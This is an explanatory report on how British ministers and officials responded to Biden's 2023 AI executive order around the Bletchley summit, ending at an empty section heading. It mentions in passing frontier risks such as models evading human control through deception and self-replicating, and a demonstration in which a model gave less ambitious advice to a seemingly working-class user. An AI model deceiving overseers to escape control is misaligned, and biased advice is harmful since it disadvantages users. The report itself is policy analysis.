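# How UK ministers responded to Biden's AI executive order around the 2023 Bletchley summit

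## What Britain had planned and what Biden ordered

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to the US government on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of artificial intelligence (AI). Two days later Rishi Sunak's government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre north-west of London. Both dealt with the same few companies and much the same worry that the most capable AI models might soon help people build weapons or break into computer systems, or might slip out of human control. British ministers welcomed the order as a complement to their own plans, while many observers thought the US had upstaged Britain. Judging between these views requires knowing what each government had prepared by the time Biden signed.

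### From Washington to Bletchley

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government promised a meeting of leading countries, technology companies and researchers to agree ways of evaluating and monitoring the most serious risks. A summit on advanced AI would have had little point without the United States, home to most of the companies that build it, and Sunak secured American backing the next day. In a joint economic statement, which the Biden administration published as *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), the United States welcomed the plan and committed to attend "at a high level". According to Downing Street's account of the talks, *PM and President Biden of the USA meeting* (2023), both leaders regarded faster international cooperation on safe AI as one of the pressing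 issues of the age.

Biden (2023) went further in person, saying in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* that he was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall". He seems to have meant gathering a group of nations to work out how to handle the technology. The endorsement was warm but vague. Ten days later a British press release credited Biden with noting that the UK was "well-placed" to lead the international effort on AI safety, though it was Sunak who had used that phrase at the press conference.

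The Atlantic Declaration also said that the United States was already preparing its own comprehensive approach to AI risk. It gave no date and did not mention an executive order, but the British government knew from June that an American programme was on the way.

Meanwhile, Britain was hiring people to test AI models. In April 2023 the government had committed an initial £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose systems trained on very large amounts of data. On 18 June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual review of AI, to chair the taskforce and report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, they modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce so that the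 chair could make decisions quickly. AI companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models for safety research.

The taskforce's purpose narrowed over the summer. In June Downing Street still described its job as helping to build and adopt the next generation of safe AI. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in its first progress report the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) defined its mission as evaluating risk at the frontier of AI, since companies would otherwise be assessing the risks of their own systems. Hogarth wrote there that in June the technology department, with some 1,500 civil servants, had employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. He tracked progress by the researchers' combined years of experience, which reached 50 by September and, as Hogarth (2023) reported on the day Biden signed the order,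 150 by the end of October. This is an odd measure, because one veteran counts for as much as several newcomers, but the increase from three years still shows that the taskforce had built a real team. By then it had 11 partner organisations, and its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

The summit's scope was deliberately narrow. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. It singled out the risks of misuse, for example by someone planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, meaning advanced systems that no longer act on human values and intentions. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing international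 bodies and each country's domestic policy. Attendance would be limited to around 100 people.

Officials set five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI
- a process for further international collaboration
- measures that individual organisations should take
- areas for joint research, including the evaluation of models and new standards
- a showcase of what safe AI could do for the public good

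None of these called for a treaty or a binding rule.

Critics objected to the summit's focus and its vocabulary. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had dismissed "frontier model" in July as a moving-target term that shields existing models from regulation. The complaint has some merit against the British definition, because a model that counts as frontier in 2023 will stop counting once better ones arrive, even if it can still do harm. This hardly matters for a two-day meeting, but it would be a significant flaw in a statute.

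### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, set out the British position at the Royal Society six days before the summit. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, that terrorists and criminals could use it, and that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity might lose control of it completely. He quoted the statement in which hundreds of experts had ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but he told people not to lose sleep over it and conceded that some experts thought it would never happen. A UK government discussion paper written for the summit covered similar risks (misuse, social harms and loss of control), with a note that it did not represent government policy.

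Sunak argued that the only people then testing AI for safety were the companies developing it, which were competing to build the best models quickest, and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. He said he would establish "the world's first AI Safety Institute", which would examine new types of AI for everything from bias to the most extreme dangers and share its work with other countries. It would also continue the taskforce's work long term. His stated goal was an international approach in which partners make sure that systems are safe before release, a practice known as pre-deployment testing. He also proposed an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of AI science. Washington announced its own safety institute soon afterwards, on 1 November.

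Sunak's answer on legislation was "not to rush to regulate". He said that Britain presumes in favour of innovation, and that nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. The second reason only supports delay, since it weakens as the testers learn more. It also fits badly with his complaint that the companies should not mark their own homework. Outside checkers need access to the companies' systems, and without a law the companies decide who gets it.

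Sunak would presumably have replied that the companies had already agreed. He told the Royal Society that they had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Four days later, the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said only that the companies had committed in June to give access, and that the taskforce had since been working with them to secure it. Sunak's statement is consistent with the report only if he meant that the companies had promised access.

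Standing beside Biden in June, Sunak had presented the freedom to regulate AI "more quickly and flexibly" as a benefit of leaving the European Union. By the autumn, the government was putting flexibility ahead of speed. A white paper in March had proposed five principles for AI, and regulators such as the competition authority and the medicines agency had begun to act on them within their own fields. More than 400 individuals and organisations had responded to the paper. The government said in a written statement on 19 September, UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that it would reply after the summit so that it could take the outcome into account.

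### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually addressed to federal departments and agencies. It can have the force of law, but Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for the Congressional Research Service, that the president must draw on powers either granted by the Constitution or delegated by Congress. A president can therefore tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but cannot create a new licensing regime for AI companies by order alone. Courts can review an order, and Congress can cancel the effect of one that rests on delegated power. A later president can generally revoke an order, as Donald Trump did with Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, according to a note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

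Biden needed an existing statute to impose requirements on private companies. He used the Defense Production Act, which he said at the signing was for the most urgent moments, such as war or the development of COVID vaccines. A separate rule on cloud computing relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Nearly everything else in the order was a task for the government itself. The order directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024).

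### The provisions on testing

The order's main target was the "dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), is useful across many contexts, and can perform tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its maker has added safeguards meant to block such uses.

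Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from any company developing such a model or showing an intention to do so. A company would have to tell the federal government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protects that work against sophisticated threats
- who owns and holds the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who stole them could use to run the model), and how the company guards them
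- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company did about the results

Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report the clusters' location and total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better criteria, the duty to report would depend on numerical thresholds, including counts of operations (single arithmetical steps).

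| What triggers a report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Training any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in total |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in total |
| Having a computing cluster in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second |

A cluster exactly at the order's limit, running at full capacity, would reach the general-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer. The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. The rule probably covered no general models at the time. The Congressional Research Service cites researchers' estimates that 10²⁶ operations exceeded the computing power used to train any existing model, with OpenAI's GPT-4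 just below the threshold. Biden was setting rules for the next generation of models, which is why the duty to report planned training mattered.

Biden's order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency within the Commerce Department, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for red-team testing and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST would also help make test environments available. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to produce a plan for building its own tools to detect nuclear, chemical, biological and other threats.

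The two timetables left a gap of about six months in which companies would report without a common standard. For that period, Biden asked companies for the results of any relevant red-team tests they had run, so a company that had run none would have had no results to send. The relevant tests covered dangers involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

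Biden described these requirements in stronger terms at the signing ceremony. In the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he said that he would make companies prove their most powerful systems safe before allowing their use, and share "rigorous independent test results". Under the order's reporting section (4.2), however, a company had to report but did not need approval to release its model. The section also did not require testers to be independent of the company. Biden added, more accurately, that Congress still needed to act.

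Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. On its face, the rule would cover a British laboratory renting American servers.

The order covered more than testing. Biden also commissioned reports on AI's effects on jobs, guidance against discrimination in hiring, housing and public benefits, and research on privacy-protecting technologies. Federal agencies were to appoint chief AI officers and adopt minimum safeguards where their own use of AI affected people's rights or safety. British officials had left much of this out of the summit.

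### What each government held on 30 October

Sunak had said in his speech that the UK was doing far more than other countries to keep its people safe. At the signing, Biden called his order the most significant action any government had taken on AI safety. Britain had a working team, £100 million and promises from companies, but no statute it could use if a company changed its mind. The United States had a statute, but its first compulsory reports were up to three months away and its testing guidelines up to nine. Even then, American officials would receive documents about a model, whereas the British testers wanted access to the model itself.

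In principle, those instruments could work well together, since a tester with access to a model can check what its maker has reported. But section 4.2 requires companies to send their reports to the federal government and does not mention allies. Elsewhere in the order, Biden instructed the State and Commerce Departments to work with other countries on voluntary commitments and technical standards. That falls well short of exchanging test results, for which Britain and the United States would need a separate agreement.

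## What ministers and officials said about the order

The White House was the first to describe the order as a complement to the British summit. Its fact sheet *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), released on the day of the signing, said that Biden's actions "support and complement" the meeting at Bletchley. The same sentence also covered Japan's leadership of the G7's work on AI, India's chairmanship of the Global Partnership on AI and talks at the United Nations. The fact sheet listed Britain among 20 countries that American officials had consulted, along with the European Union. The phrase was a courtesy to several partners. British ministers did not comment on the order for a few days, and they gave the word "complement" more weight when they adopted it.

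### The first four days

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, had an early chance to respond when she spoke on 30 October at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit. In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, she praised the British taskforce and the planned safety institute, and said that a global challenge demanded a global solution. She did not mention the order, but this probably means little, because she spoke in the morning in London, when the working day in Washington had hardly begun.

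In her speech opening the summit on 1 November, *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan again did not mention the order, though by then she had had time to read about it. She mainly announced the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of frontier AI that the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed. She was welcoming all of them and did not single out any foreign government's domestic policy, which may be enough to explain the omission.

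Sunak met Vice President Kamala Harris at Downing Street the same day. In *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting*, Harris (2023) thanked him for hosting the summit, and he called the speech she had just given in London "incredibly significant". Neither mentioned the order in front of the press. No readily available speech, interview, post or Downing Street briefing from 30 October to 1 November seems to include a British minister's comment on it, though a passing remark could easily have been missed.

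Sunak broke the silence on 2 November, when he told Harris at a round table of leaders that the order was "very welcome in this climate", according to a Press Association report in LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). He did not elaborate, and his speech later that day, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), listed the summit's achievements without mentioning the order. He said "very welcome" again at his closing press conference, but Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) shows that he was referring to the new American safety institute.

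British diplomats who spoke anonymously to the Guardian went further than Sunak and credited the order with helping to focus the talks at Bletchley. Their claim is harder to check than his, and the summit's hosts had an obvious reason to describe a competing announcement as helpful.

### The officials' assessment

The first detailed British assessment of the order came on 8 November, when Emran Mian and Matt Clifford, who had both worked on the summit, gave evidence to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Mian was the senior civil servant for digital technologies in Donelan's department. Clifford, a technology investor, was in his last week as one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. The transcript of their evidence is *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

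Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked what they made of the order. Mian said his department was still studying it, and that he and his colleagues had had good conversations with American officials beforehand. His initial view was that the order covered much of the same ground as the summit and the government's March white paper combined. He said some of it differed because the two countries had different legal systems, but he saw "a high level of commonality" in the issues each government had identified.

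Clifford added that the British team had talked to the White House and the Commerce Department weekly, and then daily, before the summit. He said that the order went well beyond safety, but that on safety the Americans had taken a similar approach to the British and sorted the risks into much the same categories, misuse and loss of control. He also saw an emerging consensus that governments needed enough expertise of their own to check the developers' work.

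Clifford was right about the categories of risk, as Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model shows. But Mian could match the order's full range only by adding the white paper, which offered regulators a set of principles, whereas Biden had given his agencies tasks and deadlines. The two governments had similar worries, but Mian's word "commonality" does not establish whether they had equipped themselves to respond in similar ways.

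Clifford was less complimentary about the order later in the session. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP, feared that safety checks would cost so much that only big developers could afford them. Clifford replied that this was why Britain had concentrated on the makers of the most powerful models. He said a potential criticism of both the EU's AI Act and Biden's order was that they tried to anticipate everything that might go wrong "right down to the two-person SME" (small or medium-sized enterprise). That describes the order's reporting rules poorly, because they applied to models and computing clusters so large that few companies could afford them. It fits the rest of the order better, because those provisions were broad, but most of them instructed federal agencies, and Clifford had earlier called that breadth necessary.

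### "Complemented" and "in lockstep"

In her statement on the summit to the House of Commons on 9 November, Donelan said that Britain had gone further than any other country by getting the main AI companies to publish their safety policies, alongside a British catalogue of possible policies. She said this had led to transparency and a race to the top, "complemented by the recent US executive order" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, vol. 740, 2023).

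In context, this is a fairly narrow claim. Seven companies had published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A published policy sets out for the public what a company intends to do, while a report under the order would show officials what it had actually done, so the two do complement each other. However, only American officials would receive the reports, so Donelan's staff could not compare a company's promises with its record unless the US government or the company shared them.

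She made a larger claim when answering Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee. She told him that a great deal was possible without legislation, including encouraging "partners such as America to go further", and that the two countries were acting "in lockstep" on this. She seemed to suggest that British encouragement had contributed to the order. It may have influenced details, but the Americans had said in June that they were preparing their own comprehensive approach, and the White House fact sheet traced the order to Biden's earlier work, including voluntary commitments from 15 companies. Mian, who was closer to the discussions, had said only that there had been good conversations. A written statement from Donelan's department on the same day, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), did not mention the order.

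Five days later in the House of Lords, Lord Bassam, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would put provisions similar to the order into UK law. According to Hansard (2023), Viscount Camrose, the minister responsible for AI, answered that Britain was "aligned with the United States" in taking a proportionate and evidence-led approach, and that the white paper had not committed the government to new legislation. Because he cited agreement with the United States while declining to do what it had just done, his answer makes sense only if alignment means sharing a general attitude to regulation.

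Donelan discussed the order again on 13 December, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked her about it. She said she saw different countries' domestic policies as complementary, and that it was "no coincidence" that the order had appeared in the same week as the summit, but did not say who had chosen the week. This time she attributed the word "lockstep" to the White House team. She acknowledged that Britain was taking a slightly different approach because it wanted to foster innovation.

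### How well the programmes fitted together

One way to test the claim is to imagine an American company finishing, in spring 2024, a model large enough to come under the order. By then the company would have had to file its reports with the federal government, but it could choose its own safety tests until NIST issued its guidelines.

Clifford had explained to the committee why companies' own tests were insufficient. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, mostly with its own staff and a few contractors, and he thought this responsible. But a private company does not know enough about the most serious cyber and biological threats to test for them properly. OpenAI also had little competition at the time. With rivals close behind, a company would lose more from each extra month of testing. Government testers with access to secret intelligence could therefore add something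 that the order's reports lacked, which is the best argument for calling the British programme a complement to the order.

Their access would come from the agreement that Sunak announced on 2 November, after a meeting of ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies (by Clifford's count). China did not attend. Clifford said this had always been the plan, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and the testing required governments to trust each other on security. Seven of the nine companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.

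Donelan told MPs that the summit had secured "Government-led testing" of models before their release. The agreement itself, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautiously worded. Governments recognised an increasing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", before and after release, on models developed within their own countries. A government could fulfil that role by ensuring someone else did the testing. Since most of the companies were American, the main responsibility for their models would fall to the US government. Governments in countries where people only used a model kept their existing responsibility to protect their citizens, but the signatories gave them no right to examine the model.

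Clifford called the agreement non-binding and said the companies could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", although he believed they had signed in good faith. The next day Donelan assured the Commons that models due within six months would be tested before release, an assurance that depended on the companies' goodwill.

Some practical arrangements were also unfinished. Sunak had welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. Six days later Clifford said that his colleagues were still negotiating formal access agreements with the three leading laboratories, which were very complex because they involved commercial secrets and security issues. The British wanted to use a model in whatever form the public would have it, without the company keeping a record of their questions for use in later models. They were not asking for the model's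 weights. Clifford thought this access was enough for the tests they planned. That seems reasonable for a chatbot, but his own rule was that testers would need the full model if a company meant to release it openly for anyone to alter.

If the company kept its word, the British would be better prepared than the Americans to take up the offer in the spring of 2024. At Bletchley the taskforce had shown early work on misuse, social harms, and AI systems acting independently of the people in charge of them. In one demonstration, a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. American officials had no guidelines for red-team testing yet, and their safety institute was a week old when Mian and Clifford gave evidence. Donelan said in December that Britain had the only institute "up and running" that could evaluate the next generation of models.

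Donelan had some grounds for saying so, since Britain was some months ahead in setting up a team, but her officials were less definite. Pressed on whether the institute was fully operational, Mian first said that in many ways it was, then that he "would not say that", because his colleagues were still building the team and other scientists had yet to review much of its work. Donelan confirmed that the institute had tested only existing models, because the next ones, which worried ministers most, were not ready. The institute also needed computing power. Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, told the Commons that earlier in the year the government had had less of it than Finland or Italy. Donelan answered that she had put £300 million into research computers at Cambridge and Bristol, and that the first would start work before the end of the year.

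Nothing required American officials to tell London if they found something alarming in the company's reports. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the copy of the order that Biden sent to Congress, mentions "information sharing" with allies in section 11, but only as part of the work on technical standards. At Bletchley, the governments said they "will plan to" share the results of their evaluations with countries where the model would be available, if they could do so safely, securely and appropriately. The UK government's press release shortened the condition to "where relevant", and either wording would let a government withhold a result.

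British testers who found a fault in the model could likewise tell Washington but did not have to. The order did not clearly require the company to pass on their findings either, because until NIST produced its guidelines it asked for the results of tests that "the company has conducted", which might not include a British government test. In November 2023 each country had something the other lacked, so "complementary" was a fair description. The arrangement would work only if the company let the British test the model and the two governments then decided to talk to each other.

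### The argument over a British bill

The King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's legislative plans, contained no bill on AI. MPs and peers repeatedly raised the contrast with Washington, though the two main critics in the Commons on 9 November wanted different things.

Rodda wanted binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. He said the Prime Minister had warned that terrorists might use AI to spread destruction, yet every commitment the government had obtained was voluntary. He asked how the government would compel a new company to join the scheme, and what would stop an existing member from leaving. The United States, he said, had "moved ahead with mandatory regulation for safety and security". Biden's order did make reporting mandatory, but it did not regulate the decision to release a model.

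Clark was more concerned with AI already in use. The March white paper had said that the government expected to legislate to make existing regulators pay "due regard" to its principles for AI. With an extensive order in force in the United States and the EU about to complete its own act, he urged Donelan to take a last opportunity to legislate before the general election, arguing that otherwise other countries would set the rules. The day before, he had told her officials that if the government missed this session, Parliament could not legislate until 2025.

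Donelan replied to Rodda that Britain already had regulators and that a bill would take about a year, while the next models would arrive within six months. She told Clark, as Sunak had argued, that ministers should understand the risks before legislating. The disagreement was about timing, since Donelan also conceded that "we will eventually have to legislate" and Sunak had told reporters at the end of the summit that binding requirements would probably be necessary.

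On her timetable, a bill would have come too late for the next set of models, but it might still have been useful for the set after that, and voluntary testing could have continued while Parliament debated. She did not answer Rodda's questions about compulsion, presumably because the only answer without a law was persuasion.

The argument that AI is not yet understood well enough to legislate works better against Rodda's bill than against Clark's. It is hard to write detailed rules for models that nobody has built, but Clark was asking only for a duty to follow principles that the government had already published. In December he asked Donelan what harm a one-clause bill could do. She said it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that aspect of AI alone, and that she expected any eventual bill to cover other issues too. Her objection may be good parliamentary practice, but it does not concern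 how well anyone understands the technology.

The officials had offered a better defence on 8 November. Mian said the department had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed, and pointed out that Parliament had just passed the Online Safety Act and was considering bills on digital markets and data protection. Clifford argued that, apart from the most advanced general-purpose models, AI mostly made familiar problems bigger, so a regulator facing more faked photographs needed more staff and skills, and perhaps no new powers. Clark agreed this was possible but thought it "worth checking". He had asked whether the Electoral Commission could act against deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) in an election, and Mian did not yet know.

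In the Lords, the Labour peer Lord Browne of Ladyton argued that British companies that wanted to sell in America and Europe would have to follow the rules there anyway, so Britain would end up with "external regulation and none of our own". Camrose answered that British rules should work smoothly alongside foreign ones, and that AI companies were already subject to laws on data protection, competition, equality and human rights. Those laws did apply, but none that he listed would have required a company to let the British institute test a model before release.

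Some MPs supported the government. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI, told Donelan in December that people kept demanding legislation without being able to say what should be in it. Donelan confirmed to the committee that there would be no AI bill in that session. She said the EU and America would look to Britain "to fill that gap in time" while their own institutions got going.

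## The American safety institute and the talk of rivalry

Donelan expected the US AI Safety Institute to need time. Vice President Harris announced it on 1 November, the summit's opening day, six days after Sunak had promised to establish the world's first such institute. She spoke at the US embassy in London, some 50 miles from the summit.

### Harris at the embassy

About 250 people attended, including the former prime minister Theresa May. Harris spoke from 1.44 pm to 1.59 pm, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023).

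In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) agreed that AI-enabled cyber attacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then described other harms that might feel just as existential to the people affected: a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to deal with "the full spectrum of AI risk".

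White House staff had told reporters beforehand, in the background note that Bilbassy-Charters circulated, that many people wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and that Harris was using her time in Britain to argue for tackling present harms too. They named nobody, but British officials had left bias and misinformation out of the summit's original scope, so the staff probably had Bletchley in mind.

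By then the two sides were closer than the speech implied. Sunak had already said that his institute would examine everything from bias to the most extreme dangers, and Donelan said in the Brookings Institution's *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023) that she had personally led the summit's discussion of societal harms. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for controls on AI, told Axios (2023) that he had heard "none of the usual squabbling" at Bletchley about whether immediate or existential harms mattered more.

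Harris and Sunak differed more over legislation. She called the AI companies' voluntary commitments a first step, and said history showed that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers, communities and democracy. She wanted Congress to pass laws. Sunak had told the Royal Society the week before that Britain would not rush to legislate.

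The White House fact sheet on Harris's visit announced the institute alongside several other initiatives, including draft rules for the US government's own use of AI, $200 million from ten charitable foundations, and the support of 31 countries, Britain among them, for an American declaration on military AI. The fact sheet also recommended working with Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, against AI-generated scam calls. Harris said she intended her government's domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy".

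Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, gave delegates at Bletchley the news herself the same day. In her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023), she welcomed the British institute and announced the American one in the same sentence, and promised a formal partnership between them.

### What each institute was for

Sunak launched the British institute on 2 November, as the summit closed. The plans below come from the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Raimondo's speech and the White House fact sheet.

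| | UK AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, within the Commerce Department |
| Starting point | The Frontier AI Taskforce and its staff | NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk |
| Main work | Testing frontier models before and after release; safety research | Writing guidelines, benchmarks and standards for tests; evaluating models, including by red-teaming |
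| Help for regulators | Technical tools, such as ways of checking training data for bias | Technical guidance on watermarks, discrimination, transparency and privacy |
| Outside partners | The Alan Turing Institute, Singapore's government, the US institute | A consortium of universities, companies and non-profits; peer institutes abroad, including Britain's |

The British institute would mainly test models, and its first task was to have its methods ready before the next generation came out. The American institute, as part of NIST, would mainly write standards, though it would also run tests. According to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*, neither would have direct power to make rules.

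Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November that the British institute's £100 million would last until the end of the next financial year, and that the government would continue that level of funding to the end of the decade. The institute would have priority on the new research computers at Cambridge and Bristol. Neither Harris nor Raimondo mentioned a budget for the American institute.

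Both institutes planned to evaluate the same companies' models, so they risked duplicating each other's work. Rebecca Long Bailey asked Mian how his department would avoid this. He answered that the civil servants who dealt with other countries' AI initiatives had also set up the summit, and that Britain's head start would make it a useful partner. He did not suggest how the two institutes might divide the work.

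The Americans also had their own reason for wanting an institute. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who later advised the American institute, says in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that its main aim was to design and run the tests that companies had agreed to in their voluntary commitments to the White House. Those commitments dated from the summer, so on his account the Biden administration would have needed such a body even if Sunak had never made his speech.

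### Signs of rivalry

The Guardian reported that some British officials had hoped other countries would endorse Britain's taskforce as the international hub for testing AI. An American institute made that much less likely, because most of the leading companies were American and the US government was unlikely to let a foreign team test them once it had its own. The British press release of 2 November still called Britain's new institute a "global hub". It included supportive statements from seven AI companies and several governments, though the German government's was more reserved, saying it was "interestedly taking notice".

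Bloomberg reported that the United States was reluctant to give up much of the leadership on AI to a close ally. It also reported that Harris had spoken away from the conference to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with how much she got. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said that the US "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing of the announcements "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead.

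Other journalists were blunter. Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt opened their Politico report with the sentence "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss" (reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project, an American campaign group, 2024). *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'* (Stickings, 2023) described the American institute as "imitating" Sunak's. *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (The Spectator Australia, 2023) was one of the few articles to take the view that Harris had upstaged nobody, and it dismissed her speech as "14 minutes of waffle".

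The best evidence that the Americans were competing for leadership comes from the White House. It told reporters in a background note that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and that the United States could bring about global action in a way that no other country could. The White House would not have said this if it had wanted only to support its host.

Before the summit began, Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, doubted that Britain would lead. In the BBC's *US announces 'strongest global action yet' on AI safety*, he said Biden's order did not necessarily fit Britain's aims for the week. The Americans had mentioned the summit under the heading of advancing American leadership abroad, which he took to show that they knew they were "the big player here alongside China". The heading is weak evidence, because the White House used it for its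 work with every foreign partner. His point that American companies were driving the technology forward has better support. Investors put $4.4 billion into British AI companies in 2022, less than a tenth of what American ones received, according to Stanford University figures cited by Bloomberg.

Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and frequent critic of the industry, told the BBC that the order covered both current and long-term risks and had some teeth, "though probably not enough". He thought the summit had narrowed its focus to long-term risk, and he could not see what authority it would have. His doubt about its authority proved justified, since delegates agreed to nothing binding. His complaint about scope fitted the summit officials had first described better than the one that took place, which included a session on societal harms.

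A week later, Nover judged in *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?* that Biden had stolen some of it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, told him that Sunak had needed the summit "to project success at home", with his party far behind in the polls and an election due by January 2025. Dev Saxena of the consultancy Eurasia Group credited Downing Street with "a great event" but pointed out that the White House had produced the most detailed AI policy of any US administration. Sunak could have had a successful summit in the same week that Biden had the more substantial policy.

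### Signs of co-ordination

A British official told Bloomberg that the United States had informed London of its plans for an institute months earlier, and that the two governments had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official said the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements. Both officials had an interest in denying any friction, but Harris's speech, at least, was public knowledge by 26 October. That day LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) carried a Press Association report that she would speak about American AI policy on 1 November, and that British officials did not expect her to overshadow the summit. The Prime Minister's spokesman said it was logical for both countries to be "at the forefront", because they had the leading companies.

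Mian gave MPs a slightly different account of the institute, saying that the United States had "confirmed shortly before the summit" that it would create one. Both accounts can be true if the Americans mentioned the idea in the summer and decided in the autumn. In that case, when Sunak promised the world's first AI safety institute on 26 October, he probably knew that an American one might follow within days.

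Raimondo's best-known remark is weaker evidence of rivalry than it first appears, because she was conceding that countries compete in order to argue that they should co-operate anyway. Bloomberg quoted her as telling the summit that "we will compete as nations", but the same sentence began with her view that countries had to find global solutions together. In her prepared text she said that "even as nations compete vigorously", they "can and must" look for such solutions, and then recalled how the superpowers had co-operated over nuclear weapons.

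She gave the British a warmer quotation for their press release the next day, saying that the UK institute would work "in lockstep" with the American one. Donelan may have got the word from this quotation when she used it in the Commons a week later. The release announced that Britain had already agreed partnerships with the US institute and with Singapore, but this was premature for the American one. Raimondo had committed her government to establishing a formal partnership, and on 8 November Mian was still "picking up the conversation" about how Britain would work with an institute that the Americans "may create". The two governments signed their agreement the following April.

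On balance, the two governments had co-ordinated their announcements but were also competing for credit. Morten Løkkegaard, a Danish member of the European Parliament, told Axios that "everyone wants to show their own audience they are on top of this." Both Sunak and Biden faced elections within about fifteen months. Sunak had built the week around British leadership, so even an American announcement he had known about was bound to draw some attention away from him.

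### Sunak's replies

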